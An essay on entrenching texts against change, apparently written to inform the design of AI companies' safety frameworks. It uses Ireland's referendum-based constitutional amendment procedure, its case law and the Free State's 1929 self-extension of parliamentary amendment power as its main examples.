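# Ireland's referendum rule for constitutional change as a model for protecting AI developers' safety commitments

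## Why some texts are made hard to change

A change to the Constitution of Ireland takes effect only if a majority of those voting in a referendum approve it, and the text has not changed in any other way since 1941. Frontier developers, the companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the limit of current capability, also publish texts that are supposed to limit what they do. These texts set out how a company will test its models for severe dangers and what it will do if it finds one, but the company can rewrite its own text.

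About 40 per cent of current constitutions provide for referendums on amendments, according to *Constitutional Amendment Procedures* (Böckenförde 2017), a guide for people who draft constitutions. Ireland has a strict version of this rule and, like Australia, Denmark and Japan, requires a referendum for every amendment. Whether a similar rule could hold an AI company to its published commitments depends on how these rules work and what the company has promised.

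### Entrenchment

A rule is entrenched if it is harder to change than the ordinary rules of the same body. In *Why entrench?*, the legal scholar Barber (2016) calls an institution's ordinary procedures its "default rules", which include its quorum and the number of times it must vote on a proposal. An area of law is entrenched if changing it takes a more arduous process than these rules require. Gilbert (2017), in *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse*, points out that a law that takes two thirds of the votes to change is entrenched relative to laws that a bare majority can change. The same threshold would not entrench a rule in a club that decided everything by two thirds.

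Gilbert finds the device in church constitutions, company charters and city charters as well as national constitutions. Homeowners' associations, which manage the shared property of a housing development, are an everyday example. Under Florida law, changing an association's documents takes two thirds of the members' voting interests unless the documents say otherwise. If the documents cap the board's annual spending, the board cannot remove the cap on its own and has to persuade the members, whose money it wants to spend.

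Germany provided a constitutional example in December 2024. Until then, most of the rules on the structure of its Federal Constitutional Court stood in an ordinary statute, which a simple majority in parliament could amend. Hamenstädt's *Strengthening the Resilience of the German Federal Constitutional Court* explains that this had begun to look dangerous because a governing party in Poland had moved to take control of the constitutional court there, and because the writer Maximilian Steinbeis had sketched in 2019 how a German government might do the same. In Steinbeis's story, a new chancellor uses a simple majority to add a third panel of judges to the court's existing two, and assigns it every case brought against the government.

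Parliament responded by moving the number of panels, the number of judges and their single twelve-year term into the Basic Law, the German constitution, where a change needs a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Nancy Faeser, then interior minister, said in the German Federal Ministry of the Interior's *It must not be possible for the rule of law* (2024) that the purpose was to prevent anyone from sabotaging the rule of law "from within". In the lower house, the change needed the votes of 489 of the 733 members and received 600. Hamenstädt notes that Parliament deliberately acted before an election two months away, after which a party hostile to the change could have blocked it with only a little over a third of the seats.

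The far-right Alternative for Germany objected that the mainstream parties were cementing their own influence over the court, according to ABC News' *German lawmakers back plan to protect supreme court against meddling*. Whatever its motives, the party pointed to a real feature of entrenchment. A large majority can restrict what later, smaller majorities may do, and nothing guarantees that it will choose those restrictions well.

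Gilbert's reasons for entrenching a rule include protecting those who have relied on it, giving passions time to cool, and making a promise that others will believe. The reason most relevant to AI companies is that whoever a rule restrains faces a temptation to change it. Böckenförde observes that people in power may want to change the rules to stay in office or to weaken the opposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constitutionalism* gives the hypothetical example of Regina, a ruler who holds every power except that of making laws about religion. If she may lift that restriction whenever she likes, it is doubtful that it binds her at all, since she will lift it when she wants to make such a law. If she must first persuade two thirds of her subjects to vote for lifting it, she is bound in a sense that most people would recognise.

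*Entrenching and Undercutting* (Perry, 2015) summarises Barber's classification of the obstacles that a rule can put in Regina's way. A rule can require an institution to express itself in a certain form, to deliberate for a certain time, or to obtain more agreement than usual. The extra agreement may come from inside the institution, as when a parliament needs a supermajority (any required share of votes above one half), or from a body that the institution does not control, which is called outside consent. A council of ministers whom Regina appoints and can dismiss could not give outside consent, as her subjects can. Even a rule requiring the votes of nine ministers in ten would constrain her very little, because she could replace those who refused.

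### Four questions about an amendment rule

An amendment rule is the clause that says who may propose a change to a text and who must agree to it. Scholars already compare constitutions on these points: the survey behind Constitute's *Constitution amendment procedure*, part of a database of national constitutions, records who may propose amendments, who approves them and by what share of the vote. A limit can do well on both counts and still fail, so comparing a constitution with a company's policy takes four questions:

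1. Who may propose a change?
2. Who must agree to it?
3. What protects the amendment rule itself?
4. Who enforces the text?

Whoever holds the sole power to propose amendments chooses their timing and wording, and can keep a change that others want from reaching a vote. This power is easy to overlook because a proposal changes nothing by itself. In Germany, the federal government, the upper house and members of the lower house can all introduce an amending bill.

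How hard a text is to change depends on who must agree as well as how many, and small differences in drafting can change the result. Böckenförde describes a chamber of 100 members in which 60 vote for an amendment, 20 vote against and 20 abstain. The amendment passes if it needs two thirds of the votes cast, because it has three quarters of them. It fails if it needs two thirds of all members, which would take 67 votes. Germany's Basic Law uses the stricter test in the lower house.

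The third question is whether the amendment rule also protects itself. Suppose Regina needs the consent of two thirds of her subjects to lift the restriction on religious laws, but can repeal the two-thirds requirement by decree. She can then repeal the requirement first and lift the restriction second, without anyone's permission. A self-protecting clause closes this loophole because it is an amendment rule that can be changed only by the procedure it sets out. The German two-thirds rule for constitutional amendments is self-protecting because it is part of the Basic Law and so applies to itself.

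Germany's parliament elects constitutional judges by a two-thirds majority, which in practice means candidates must be acceptable to more than one party. The 2024 reform left this requirement in ordinary statute instead of writing it into the constitution. Hamenstädt calls this an "Achilles heel" because a government with a simple majority could reduce the threshold to a simple majority and then elect its own candidates. The threshold was kept out of the constitution for a reason. Had it been included, a hostile third of either chamber could have blocked elections there, and the other parties could not have lowered the threshold.

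Enforcement is the hardest of the four. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Bishop Hoadly, who told the English king in a 1717 sermon that whoever has the final authority to interpret a law is the true lawgiver. Regina, for example, can get around a limit on her power without amending it. She orders all shops to shut on Sundays and, as her own judge, declares that the decree is about a common day of rest, not religion. Germany addresses this problem with a court whose decisions bind the other branches of government, which is why the rules on that court were worth entrenching.

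Constitutional limits arguably don't strictly need a separate enforcer, since a rule can mean one thing even while the body it binds insists that it means another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of New Zealand, where courts may not strike down legislation and parliament polices its own constitutional limits, on the whole responsibly. But a New Zealand parliament that ignored its limits would do so in public and would then have to face the voters. The example is evidence that self-enforcement can work under that kind of pressure, and it isn't clear that a private company faces anything similar.

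### What AI companies have promised

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test for and limit severe risks from its models. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models and helped originate the idea. Companies first published these frameworks voluntarily, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one that describes their approach to a list of topics.

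The central device is the if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if they are not. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the idea in 2023, described it this way in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. Frameworks usually call X a capability threshold. In Karnofsky's example, the threshold is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon.

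Once a model reaches that threshold, the developer may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them, because anyone who has the weights may be able to remove the model's training to refuse. A developer that cannot do both should neither deploy the model nor keep it. Karnofsky adds that in practice this probably means pausing further development when warning signs appear.

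No one can run the decisive experiment to establish whether a model is near the threshold, because it would mean asking novices to build a weapon. Developers instead use proxies, which range from laboratory tasks with harmless substitutes to written questions that are much easier than the real task. A model that does badly on the easy questions is probably far from the threshold, but a good score is harder to interpret. A framework can therefore require the safeguards once tests suggest that the capability is close. These decisions leave room for judgment, and the developer usually makes them.

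Companies' safety frameworks differ in their details. OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, requires safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches "High" capability, and during development for one that reaches "Critical" capability, whether or not the company plans to release it. All twelve frameworks that METR compared provided for their own revision. Nine had capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that METR counted.

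The amendment rule is unusually important for if-then commitments because a company can adopt them while they cost almost nothing. Karnofsky recommends them partly as a compromise: people who expect dangerous capabilities soon get real safeguards, and people who doubt that such capabilities will ever arrive expect to pay for little more than some testing. The main cost comes when a model crosses the threshold and the safeguard is not ready, because the company then has a valuable product that its own policy forbids it to sell. That is also when it has the most reason to reread the policy and decide that the threshold was badly drawn. It may be right, because the science of testing models is young and early thresholds may well be mistaken. Regina is in a similar position when she first wants to pass a religious law.

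In May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) at a summit in Seoul. Four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. The companies also committed, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

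The same document lets them change course. Because the science is still developing, a company's approach to meeting the commitments "may evolve". The company will then announce the change in public updates and give its reasons. This is a notice duty, a requirement to publish or explain a change without anyone having the power to stop it. The Seoul text sets few limits under any of the four questions. A company can propose a change to its own framework and adopt it without anyone else's agreement. Other "trusted actors" and, "as appropriate", home governments should only have input when the company defines its thresholds. Nothing protects the notice duty itself, which is as voluntary as the rest. Enforcement relies on each company's internal accountability arrangements, and the company is asked to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all".

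### A strong and a weak form of the question

The most demanding aim of entrenching a safety framework would be to stop a developer from weakening its commitments. The German reform had a similar aim, as does the Irish referendum. In both cases, a government cannot make the change it wants without the required votes. A developer would have to give people outside the company the power to block changes, and make sure that the company could not remove them when they refused.

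In its weak form, the question is whether an entrenched text could stop the developer from weakening its commitments quietly, through a vague redefinition or an unannounced edit. The developer could still change its mind openly.

British courts treat some statutes as "constitutional" and will not let a later act override them by implication, even though the Westminster parliament can repeal any law by simple majority and no court can strike down its acts. In *Constitutional entrenchment and parliamentary sovereignty*, Young (2023) imagines one act giving women a right to equal pay and a later one requiring that male firefighters earn more than female ones. Normally the later act would override the earlier one. If the courts class the equal-pay act as constitutional, the later act prevails only if parliament says clearly that it is overriding the earlier one. The judge Lord Hoffmann described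 a similar principle for fundamental rights, under which parliament must "squarely confront what it is doing and accept the political cost".

Young argues that such devices can have an "entrenchment effect" without binding parliament in law, particularly when legal and political pressure work together. The weak form is therefore worth taking seriously, since embarrassment can deter. But a bare notice duty lacks the check that British courts provide. They decide whether parliament has been clear enough, and if it has not, the old rule stands. The Seoul commitments give nobody outside the company that job, so a company can weaken its framework in vague terms and the change still takes effect.

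## How the Irish Constitution is amended

Voters and judges, both outside the government, have a part in any change to the Irish Constitution. Voters can refuse the change, and judges can intervene if the government tries to avoid the vote or influence it unfairly. Articles 46 and 47, reproduced in Legislationline's *Constitution of Ireland* (1937), set out the procedure. They would fit on a page and leave most practical details to ordinary legislation.

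### From bill to signature

An amendment begins as a bill in the Dáil, the lower house of the Irish parliament. The bill must be described as "An Act to amend the Constitution" and may not contain any other kind of proposal. A government therefore cannot attach an amendment to a popular tax cut or hide it in a long bill on another subject. It can still put several amendments into one bill, because Article 46 allows for a "proposal or proposals", so voters may have to accept or reject them together.

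The Dáil decides by a simple majority of the members present and voting. The bill then goes to the Seanad, which can delay but not stop it. If senators reject the bill or take no decision within 90 days, the Dáil can resolve that both houses are "deemed" to have passed it. Such a bill has the same status under Article 46 as any other.

The minister responsible for local government must then fix the date of the vote. Under the Law Reform Commission's updated text of the *Referendum Act 1994*, polling day must fall between 30 and 90 days after the minister's order. Before the vote, the Electoral Commission, an independent public body, must publish a general explanation of the proposal and distribute it to voters. Under the Law Reform Commission's text of the *Electoral Reform Act 2022*, the Electoral Commission must also encourage people to vote, but neither it nor its members may promote a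 particular result.

Every citizen who can vote in a Dáil election can vote in the referendum, and the amendment passes if more than half of the votes cast are in favour. There is no minimum turnout or similar threshold, although Article 47 sets one for the ordinary referendum, a vote on a bill that does not amend the Constitution. If the Dáil overrides the Seanad on such a bill, a majority of senators and at least a third of the Dáil can jointly ask the President to refer it to the people. Voters can then block the bill only if the No votes are a majority and also amount to at least a third of everyone on the electoral register. Not voting would therefore help the bill, whereas in a constitutional referendum it helps neither side. Ireland has never held an ordinary referendum, according to the Government of Ireland's *Referendums* (2017).

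The last step is the President's signature. The Electoral Commission's *Referendums* explains that the President signs the bill if a majority has voted for it and nobody has petitioned the High Court within seven days of the result's publication. Under Article 46, the President cannot refuse to sign because of an objection to the amendment itself, and must sign "forthwith" once satisfied that the Oireachtas followed the procedure and the people approved the proposal.

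Article 46 covers "any provision of this Constitution", including Articles 46 and 47, so the amendment rule also applies to itself. Since 1941, when a temporary power of the Oireachtas to amend the text alone ran out, a government that wanted to abolish constitutional referendums would have had to win one first. But Article 47 leaves the rest of the conduct of a referendum to be "regulated by law", so a simple majority in the Oireachtas could shorten the 30 days or end the Electoral Commission's role. Germany left a similar gap when it kept the two-thirds threshold for electing constitutional judges in an ordinary statute.

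### Who can refuse and who can propose

An amendment needs only a simple majority in each house of parliament and in a referendum. The Constitution is hard to change because the government needs the consent of voters, whom it cannot appoint, dismiss or discipline. In 1959 the governing party, Fianna Fáil, asked voters to replace Ireland's proportional voting system with first past the post, which was likely to give Fianna Fáil more seats as the largest party. Voters rejected the change on the same day they elected the party's leader, Éamon de Valera, as President, and rejected it again in 1968. The episode fits well with Böckenförde's worry about people in power changing the rules to stay there, and a bare majority of voters was enough to block the change.

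Voters can reject an amendment, but they cannot put one on the ballot by petition, even though Article 6 of the Constitution gives the people the right "in final appeal, to decide all questions of national policy" (Constitute Project, *Ireland 1937 (rev. 2015)*). Any member of the Dáil may introduce an amending bill, but it cannot pass without a majority, which the government normally controls.

The referendum requirement has delayed Ireland's entry into the Unified Patent Court, a common court for patent disputes in participating European Union (EU) countries. Ireland signed an agreement to join in February 2013. The Law Society Gazette's *Government puts off patent court referendum* explains that joining requires a change to Article 29, because it would transfer cases from the Irish courts to an international one. The government planned a referendum for June 2024 and then postponed it.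 Pinsent Masons' *Renewed interest in Irish UPC referendum welcomed* notes that the delay followed two referendum defeats that March. Supporters next hoped for a vote in October 2025, but Lewis Silkin's *Ireland's UPC referendum likely delayed again* (2025) reports that a government action plan published a month earlier did not mention it.

Opposition politicians cannot force a referendum either; they can only call for one. The Irish Times' *Opposition TDs call for referendum on proposed scrapping of triple lock* (2026) reports that in November 2026 some of them demanded a vote on the government's plan to let 12 or more troops serve overseas without a United Nations mandate.

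The government's control over proposals does little harm when an amendment would loosen a restriction on the government, because the restriction stays in place if nobody proposes the amendment. It is a defect when people want a stricter limit, because they need the government's own majority to propose it.

### How the courts guard the procedure

A government might also avoid the voters by doing something the Constitution does not permit without proposing an amendment. The leading case on this is *Crotty v. An Taoiseach* (Supreme Court of Ireland, 1987), decided on 9 April of that year. (The Taoiseach is the Irish prime minister.) In 1972, voters had approved membership of the European Communities, the forerunners of the EU. In 1986, the government prepared to ratify the Single European Act, a treaty that amended the Communities' founding treaties and added, in its Title III, an agreement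 to cooperate on foreign policy. Raymond Crotty, a private citizen, went to court to stop the ratification.

The Supreme Court let Crotty sue, although he had suffered no particular injury, because the legislation would affect every citizen. He lost on the changes to the founding treaties. The court held that the voters of 1972 had authorised the state to join a developing organisation, and so to accept later treaty changes that left the "essential scope or objectives" of the Communities intact. Under this reading, the state neither needed a referendum for every treaty change nor had open-ended authority to agree to any change.

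Crotty won on Title III by three judges to two. *The Crotty case and EU Treaty Referendums in Ireland* (IACL-AIDC Blog, 2023) describes this as the more politically sensitive part of the case, because the Constitution gives the government exclusive executive power over foreign relations. Chief Justice Finlay, in the minority, thought that the treaty obliged Ireland only to consult and to listen, and that no other state could override its decisions. He would have left the matter to the government. Walsh, in the majority, replied that a treaty, unlike a statement of policy, also binds future governments. He reasoned that sovereignty is the right to say yes or no, and that Title III would materially qualify that right.

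Walsh also explained why the court had to act before ratification. Once Ireland had ratified the treaty, it would be bound in international law even if its government had skipped a referendum that the Constitution required, and a later ruling would not release it. The government accepted the decision and, according to Hansard (1987), the record of the British parliament, called a referendum for 26 May. Voters approved the amendment.

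The test in *Crotty* gives judges considerable discretion, because they have to work out what voters "must be deemed" to have had in mind years earlier. But a court decided whether a vote was necessary, not the government that wanted to avoid one, and a single citizen was able to bring the case.

Later cases concern governments that held the vote but tried to influence it. In 1995 the Dáil set aside £500,000 for a campaign urging a Yes vote on removing the constitutional ban on divorce. Patricia McKenna, a Green politician, asked the courts to stop the spending. The High Court refused, holding that public spending was a matter for the government and the Dáil. In *McKenna v. An Taoiseach (No. 2)* (Irish Reports, 1995), the Supreme Court reversed that decision by four to one and held that a government breaches the Constitution when it spends public money to promote a particular result.

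Articles 46 and 47 contain no such ban, as Egan pointed out in dissent. Three of the four majority judges based it on the equality of citizens, and the fourth, Blayney, on a duty of fair procedure towards the people who have to decide. Ministers may still campaign for a Yes vote, including in the media, and in O'Flaherty's view they may travel in their official cars to do so. Because the ban comes from the Constitution, the Oireachtas cannot repeal it by statute, although it could repeal the Electoral Commission's duty to stay neutral that way.

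The court extended the principle in 2012, when the government proposed an amendment on children's rights. The responsible minister had €1.1 million for the campaign, which paid for a website, a booklet and advertisements meant to inform voters without persuading them. Mark McCrystal argued that the material favoured a Yes vote, and two days before polling the Supreme Court agreed that it was "not fair, equal or impartial". Nobody had alleged bad faith, and officials had taken great care to comply with *McKenna*, but Murray (2012), one of the five judges in *McCrystal v. The Minister for Children and Youth Affairs*, held that their intentions did not settle the matter. A court should look at the broad effect of the material rather than search for unfortunate phrases. The challenger has to show a "clear disregard" of the constitutional principles, which is a less demanding test than the "blatant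 and egregious" breach that the High Court had required.

Overturning a result is much harder. The *McKenna* ruling came a week before the referendum on removing the ban on divorce, when the government had already spent half of its publicity money. The Irish Times' *A tale of two Supreme Court rulings against government referendum publicity campaigns* reports that almost 1.63 million people voted and that the Yes side won by 9,114 votes. Des Hanafin, who had campaigned against the amendment, petitioned the courts to set the result aside.

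Under the Irish Statute Book's *Referendum Act, 1994*, a petitioner must show that an offence, an obstruction or an irregularity "affected materially" the result as a whole. Hanafin could not show this. In the High Court, Mr Justice Lynch accepted that the government had acted wrongfully, but did not accept that its campaign had measurably influenced the electorate, according to The Irish Times' *Evidence of effect on voters "speculative"*. The Supreme Court dismissed Hanafin's appeal in 1996.

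It is hard to see what evidence would have been enough. The ballot is secret, and opinion polls can move in the last week of a campaign for many reasons. Challengers today also need the High Court's leave, which requires initial evidence of a problem large enough to affect the result. Decisis' *Petitioner fails to make prima facie cases of irregularities* summarises a case in which the court refused leave partly because the petitioner had no evidence that an official leaflet had misled any voter. The courts can therefore protect a referendum fairly well before the vote, but a challenger who waits for the result has to prove what changed people's minds.

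### The family and care referendums of March 2024

On 8 March 2024 the government put two amendments to the people. The Constitution describes the family as founded on marriage, and the first proposal would have widened this to include "other durable relationships". The second would have replaced Article 41.2 with a clause committing the state to "strive to support" the care that family members give one another. In Article 41.2, the state recognises the support that a woman gives it by her life within the home, and promises to try to spare mothers from having to go out to work.

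Nearly every sizeable party supported both changes. The governing parties, Fianna Fáil, Fine Gael and the Greens, campaigned for a Yes vote, as did the opposition parties Sinn Féin (the largest), Labour, the Social Democrats and People Before Profit. Two small parties, Aontú and Independent Ireland, opposed both. Some organisations supported one change and opposed the other. Free Legal Advice Centres, a legal rights group, supported the family amendment but called the care amendment "implicitly sexist" and "ineffective". Opponents of the family amendment objected that nobody could say what a durable relationship was, or how the change would affect tax and immigration law.

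Turnout was 44.4 per cent on each question, according to Ireland Votes' *39th Amendment, 2024* and *40th Amendment, 2024*. About 1.02 million people voted against the family amendment and 488,000 for it, a No vote of 67.7 per cent. About 1.11 million voted against the care amendment and 393,000 for it, a No vote of 73.9 per cent. Leo Varadkar, then Taoiseach, said that voters had given the government "two wallops" and that it would respect the result.

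The episode clearly shows the difference between requiring outside consent and requiring a supermajority. The parties in favour held well over two thirds of the seats in the Dáil, so a German-style two-thirds threshold there would have let both amendments through. The lack of a turnout requirement also mattered. On a 44.4 per cent turnout, the No votes came to about 30 per cent of registered voters on the family question and a little under 33 per cent on care. Under the rule for ordinary referendums, No votes must come to at least a third of registered voters to defeat a proposal, so both proposals would have passed despite losing heavily.

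### How rigid the rule has been

Since adopting the Constitution in 1937, Irish voters have considered 43 proposed amendments, approving 30 and rejecting 13. The returning officer's list, *Previous referendums* on referendum.ie, includes all 43 as well as the 1937 vote; the two most recent are from March 2024. Two other official sources give lower totals. The Government of Ireland's page gives 38, which is correct up to 2015 but leaves out the five votes since. The Electoral Commission's timeline has 41 entries because it combines the two 2024 proposals and omits one of the two from 1968.

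| Period | Put to voters | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941–1971 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1972–1979 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 1980s | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 1990s | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 2000s | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 2010s | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| 2020s | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **43** | **30** | **13** |

An approval rate of 70 per cent suggests that the rule is demanding but far from prohibitive. A rejection is also not final, because nothing in Article 46 stops a government from asking voters again. Voters rejected the EU's Treaty of Nice in June 2001 and approved it in October 2002. They rejected the Treaty of Lisbon in June 2008 and approved it in October 2009. They also rejected the legalisation of divorce in 1986 and narrowly approved it in 1995.

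The table also shows that the rate of change can vary widely under the same rule. Articles 46 and 47 applied throughout, yet voters approved no amendments for three decades and then 30 between 1972 and 2019. Some of that increase reflects strict enforcement. Eight of the proposals since *Crotty* concerned European treaties, and the government might have ratified some of those treaties without a referendum if the court had read the 1972 authority more broadly. A high number of amendments therefore does not by itself show that a text is easy to change.

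Comparative research has had a similar problem. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?*, an article in the *California Law Review*, describes an earlier study that ranked the German and Japanese constitutions as tied for hardest to amend. Yet Germany has amended its Basic Law more than 60 times, while Japan's constitution was not amended in its first 75 years.

In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton (2014) found that a country's amendment rule predicted constitutional change less well than its amendment culture. They define amendment culture as "the set of shared attitudes about the desirability of amendment", whatever the issue and however strong the pressure for change. Nobody can survey such attitudes across countries and centuries, so they used the rate at which a country amended its previous constitution as a proxy. If a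 country that often amended its last constitution also often amends its present one under different rules, habit may matter more than the rules.

The amendment rate of a country's previous constitution is a weak measure of its amendment culture. By this measure the United States has no such culture, because it never amended the Articles of Confederation before replacing them in 1789. Richard Albert, a constitutional scholar whose book is reviewed in Balkinization (2020), criticises the use of past amendment rates to measure culture and distinguishes three types of amendment culture. A country's past rate may also reflect durable features that have little to do with attitudes to amendment, such as its party system. The book chapter *Cultural Theories of Constitutional Amendments* presents another explanation alongside the cultural one, that amendments are more frequent when the people who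 must agree to them want similar things. Ireland also fits the measure badly. Its parliament often amended the previous constitution without referendums, which would predict frequent change after 1941, but voters did not approve an amendment until 1972.

Australia also requires a referendum for every amendment, and its voters approved 8 of 45 proposals between 1906 and 2023. Its rule is stricter than Ireland's because an amendment needs a majority in at least four of the six states as well as nationally. However, only five proposals won nationally and failed on the states. Under the Irish rule, 13 of the 45 would have passed, or 29 per cent, compared with 70 per cent in Ireland. Most of the difference in approval rates therefore has some other cause, possibly culture, the quality of the proposals or the willingness of opposition parties to support them. An AI company that copied Articles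 46 and 47 word for word could not count on getting Ireland's results.

The referendum rule still matters. These studies try to explain how often constitutions change, but someone who wants to protect a text cares more about which changes fail. The Oireachtas had already passed all 13 of the proposals that Irish voters rejected. If it could have amended the Constitution alone, those bills would presumably have become law, including both attempts to replace the voting system.

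## How the first Irish constitution lost its referendum rule

The Irish Free State, the self-governing dominion that preceded today's republic, had a constitution that lasted from December 1922 to December 1937. Its written amendment rule was stricter than Ireland's present one, but no referendum was ever held under it. Parliament could amend the constitution without a referendum for the first eight years, and it used that power to extend the period by another eight years.

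### A high threshold with a delayed start

Article 50 of the *Constitution of the Irish Free State (Saorstát Eireann)*, as printed in the Irish Statute Book, required a referendum on any amendment passed after the first eight years. More than half of registered voters had to take part, and the amendment needed the support of either a majority of registered voters or two thirds of those who voted. If 600,000 of a million registered voters took part, an amendment needed 400,000 votes, whereas today it would need just over 300,000. The 44.4 per cent turnout of March 2024 would have been too low for any amendment to pass under Article 50.

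Until December 1930, however, the Oireachtas could amend the constitution by ordinary legislation. Hugh Kennedy, who helped draft the text and later became Chief Justice, explained why in a 1932 foreword quoted in Hickey's *Revisiting Ryan v Lennon to make the case against judicial supremacy*. The drafters had agreed "at the last moment" to a period in which parliament could make drafting or verbal corrections without a referendum. This was a sensible precaution for a new text, but Article 50 allowed any amendment "within the terms of the Scheduled Treaty", the 1921 agreement with Britain that had created the state.

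Voters had a way to intervene during the first eight years. Under Article 47, two fifths of the Dáil or a majority of the Seanad could suspend a bill, including one to amend the constitution, for 90 days. Within those 90 days, three fifths of the senators or a petition signed by one in twenty registered voters could force a referendum. The two houses could exempt a bill by declaring it necessary for the immediate preservation of public peace, health or safety, so even this check depended partly on their restraint.

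### Eight years become sixteen

The Oireachtas (parliament) removed the voters' check first. Under Article 48, 75,000 voters could petition for a system that would let citizens propose laws and constitutional amendments. The Oireachtas then had to create the system or put the question to a referendum. Éamon de Valera, then in opposition, brought such a petition in 1928. A newspaper article in the Dáil record (Oireachtas, 1928) said that the head of the government, W. T. Cosgrave, "simply refused to accept" it. The newspaper considered the refusal a dangerous precedent, but thought the alternative seemed to be helping an attack on the Treaty.

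The Dáil postponed the petition until the Oireachtas had laid down a procedure for handling it, but the Oireachtas then abolished the right to petition. The *Constitution (Amendment No. 10) Bill, 1928* repealed Articles 47 and 48 and adjusted Article 50 to match. After that, neither senators nor voters could demand a referendum on an amendment during the eight-year period.

The extension became law on 14 May 1929, about a year and a half before the referendum requirement was due to begin. The Irish Statute Book's *Constitution (Amendment No. 16) Act, 1929* (1929) has a single operative section, which replaces "eight years" in Article 50 with "sixteen years".

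Hardly anyone in parliament objected. In the Dáil debate, recorded in the Oireachtas' *Constitution (Amendment No. 16) Bill, 1928* (1929), the member proposing the bill hoped that people would "not be shocked by the introduction of it". An opposition speaker had expected something more drastic and said that his side would not object, because it hoped the extra time would be used to make the constitution more satisfactory. Another member warned that if future governments amended as freely as this one, "there will not be much of the original Constitution left". In the Seanad, the recorded second-stage debate consists of one sentence of explanation, followed by the senators' agreement.

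The opposition's attitude makes sense because any party that expected to govern before 1938 stood to gain from the extension. De Valera's party, Fianna Fáil, took office in 1932. The voters stood to lose, but after the repeal of Article 47 they had no way to demand a say. Competition between parties often protects a constitution because the opposition has a reason to resist a government that is loosening its own limits, but here both sides wanted the same power.

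### *State (Ryan) v Lennon*

In 1931 the government wanted stronger powers against the Irish Republican Army (IRA), which had remained violent after the civil war. The original eight years had run out, but the extension allowed the Oireachtas to insert a long new Article 2A by ordinary law, without a referendum. The Oireachtas made almost all of the constitution subject to this article.

Article 2A set up a tribunal of five military officers whom the government could remove at will. The tribunal could impose any penalty, including death, that it thought "necessary or expedient", even if the ordinary punishment for the offence was lighter. It could also try people for acts that had not been crimes when they committed them, if a minister certified that he believed they had acted to obstruct the government or the courts. Article 43 of the constitution expressly prohibited such retroactive offences.

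Four men awaiting trial by the tribunal asked the courts to release them. According to *Fundamental Liberties in the Constitution of Ireland* (1960), the Supreme Court had to decide whether parliament could amend any part of the constitution, including the article that gave parliament that power, and whether the constitution's fundamental rights were beyond amendment. In December 1934 the court ruled against the men by two judges to one.

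Gerald FitzGibbon and James Murnaghan, the majority, held that parliament could amend Article 50 like any other article and that no right was immune from amendment. FitzGibbon accepted that the assembly that adopted the constitution in 1922 had passed its full power of amendment to parliament, subject to the Treaty. Nothing in Article 50 prohibited parliament from using the article to amend itself. He surveyed constitutions from Sweden to Mexico and found no agreement on which rights were essential. He wrote that other countries' prohibition of such measures "affords no ground for condemning as unconstitutional in this country" an amendment that parliament had passed almost unanimously. He also warned against making the courts "sovereign over both the Constitution and the people".

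Kennedy, by then Chief Justice, dissented. He read "amendment" to mean changes of detail, which did not include changes to the amendment clause. He also argued that the drafters had deliberately kept the people's right to intervene during the first eight years, through Article 47. He called it a "usurpation" for parliament to remove that right and then extend its own power. If parliament could do this once, he reasoned, it could keep doing so until the people had no voice in legislation.

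The legal philosophers Alf Ross and H. L. A. Hart later disagreed about whether a clause can authorise its own amendment. Ross thought it could not, because the new rule would owe its validity to the old rule while contradicting it, and a sound argument cannot have a conclusion that contradicts its premises. Hart replied that the contradiction disappears if the rules specify when they apply, with the old rule applying until someone uses it to make a change and the new rule applying afterwards.

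FitzGibbon's position fits Hart's answer, because Parliament changed eight years to sixteen while the eight-year rule still gave it the power to amend. Hart's answer shows that a clause can provide for its own amendment, but not whether Article 50 did, so it doesn't refute Kennedy. Ross's argument is also too broad, since it would prevent Irish voters from changing the present amendment rule by referendum.

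The wording of Article 50 supports the majority's reading. The drafters ruled out amendments that conflicted with the Treaty, so they knew how to write an exception, but they wrote none for Article 50 itself. Kennedy's reading better fits the purpose of the eight-year limit, which would not constrain parliament if parliament could extend it at will. His account of what the drafters intended is useful evidence, though it came from one participant ten years later.

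Kennedy also argued that natural law, which he regarded as having divine authority, placed some rights beyond any amendment. Hickey repeats a question from the judge and historian Gerard Hogan about what Kennedy would have written if the people had approved Article 2A in a referendum. Their approval would have made no difference to the natural-law argument, but it could have supplied the consent that was missing under the Article 50 argument. The Article 50 argument is more useful for designing an amendment rule because it doesn't require judges to decide which policies are morally permissible.

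Kennedy's view would have prevailed with one more vote. The Taranaki Daily News' *Irish Free State* (1934) reported that, on his view, every amendment since 1930 was void because none had been put to the people. These amendments included the removal of the oath of allegiance to the King and of the right of appeal to the Privy Council in London.

### What parliament changed without the voters

Article 50's last remaining restriction was that amendments had to be "within the terms of the Scheduled Treaty". Parliament had already deleted those words in the 1933 Act that abolished the oath, as the Irish Statute Book shows. The majority in *Ryan* still maintained that parliament could not amend articles based on the Treaty. But according to History Ireland's *The origins of the Irish constitution, 1928–1941* (2013), a review of Hogan's history of the period, the court ignored that parliament had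 just done so. The Privy Council then held in another case that dominion parliaments could override British legislation, which freed the Oireachtas from the Treaty as well.

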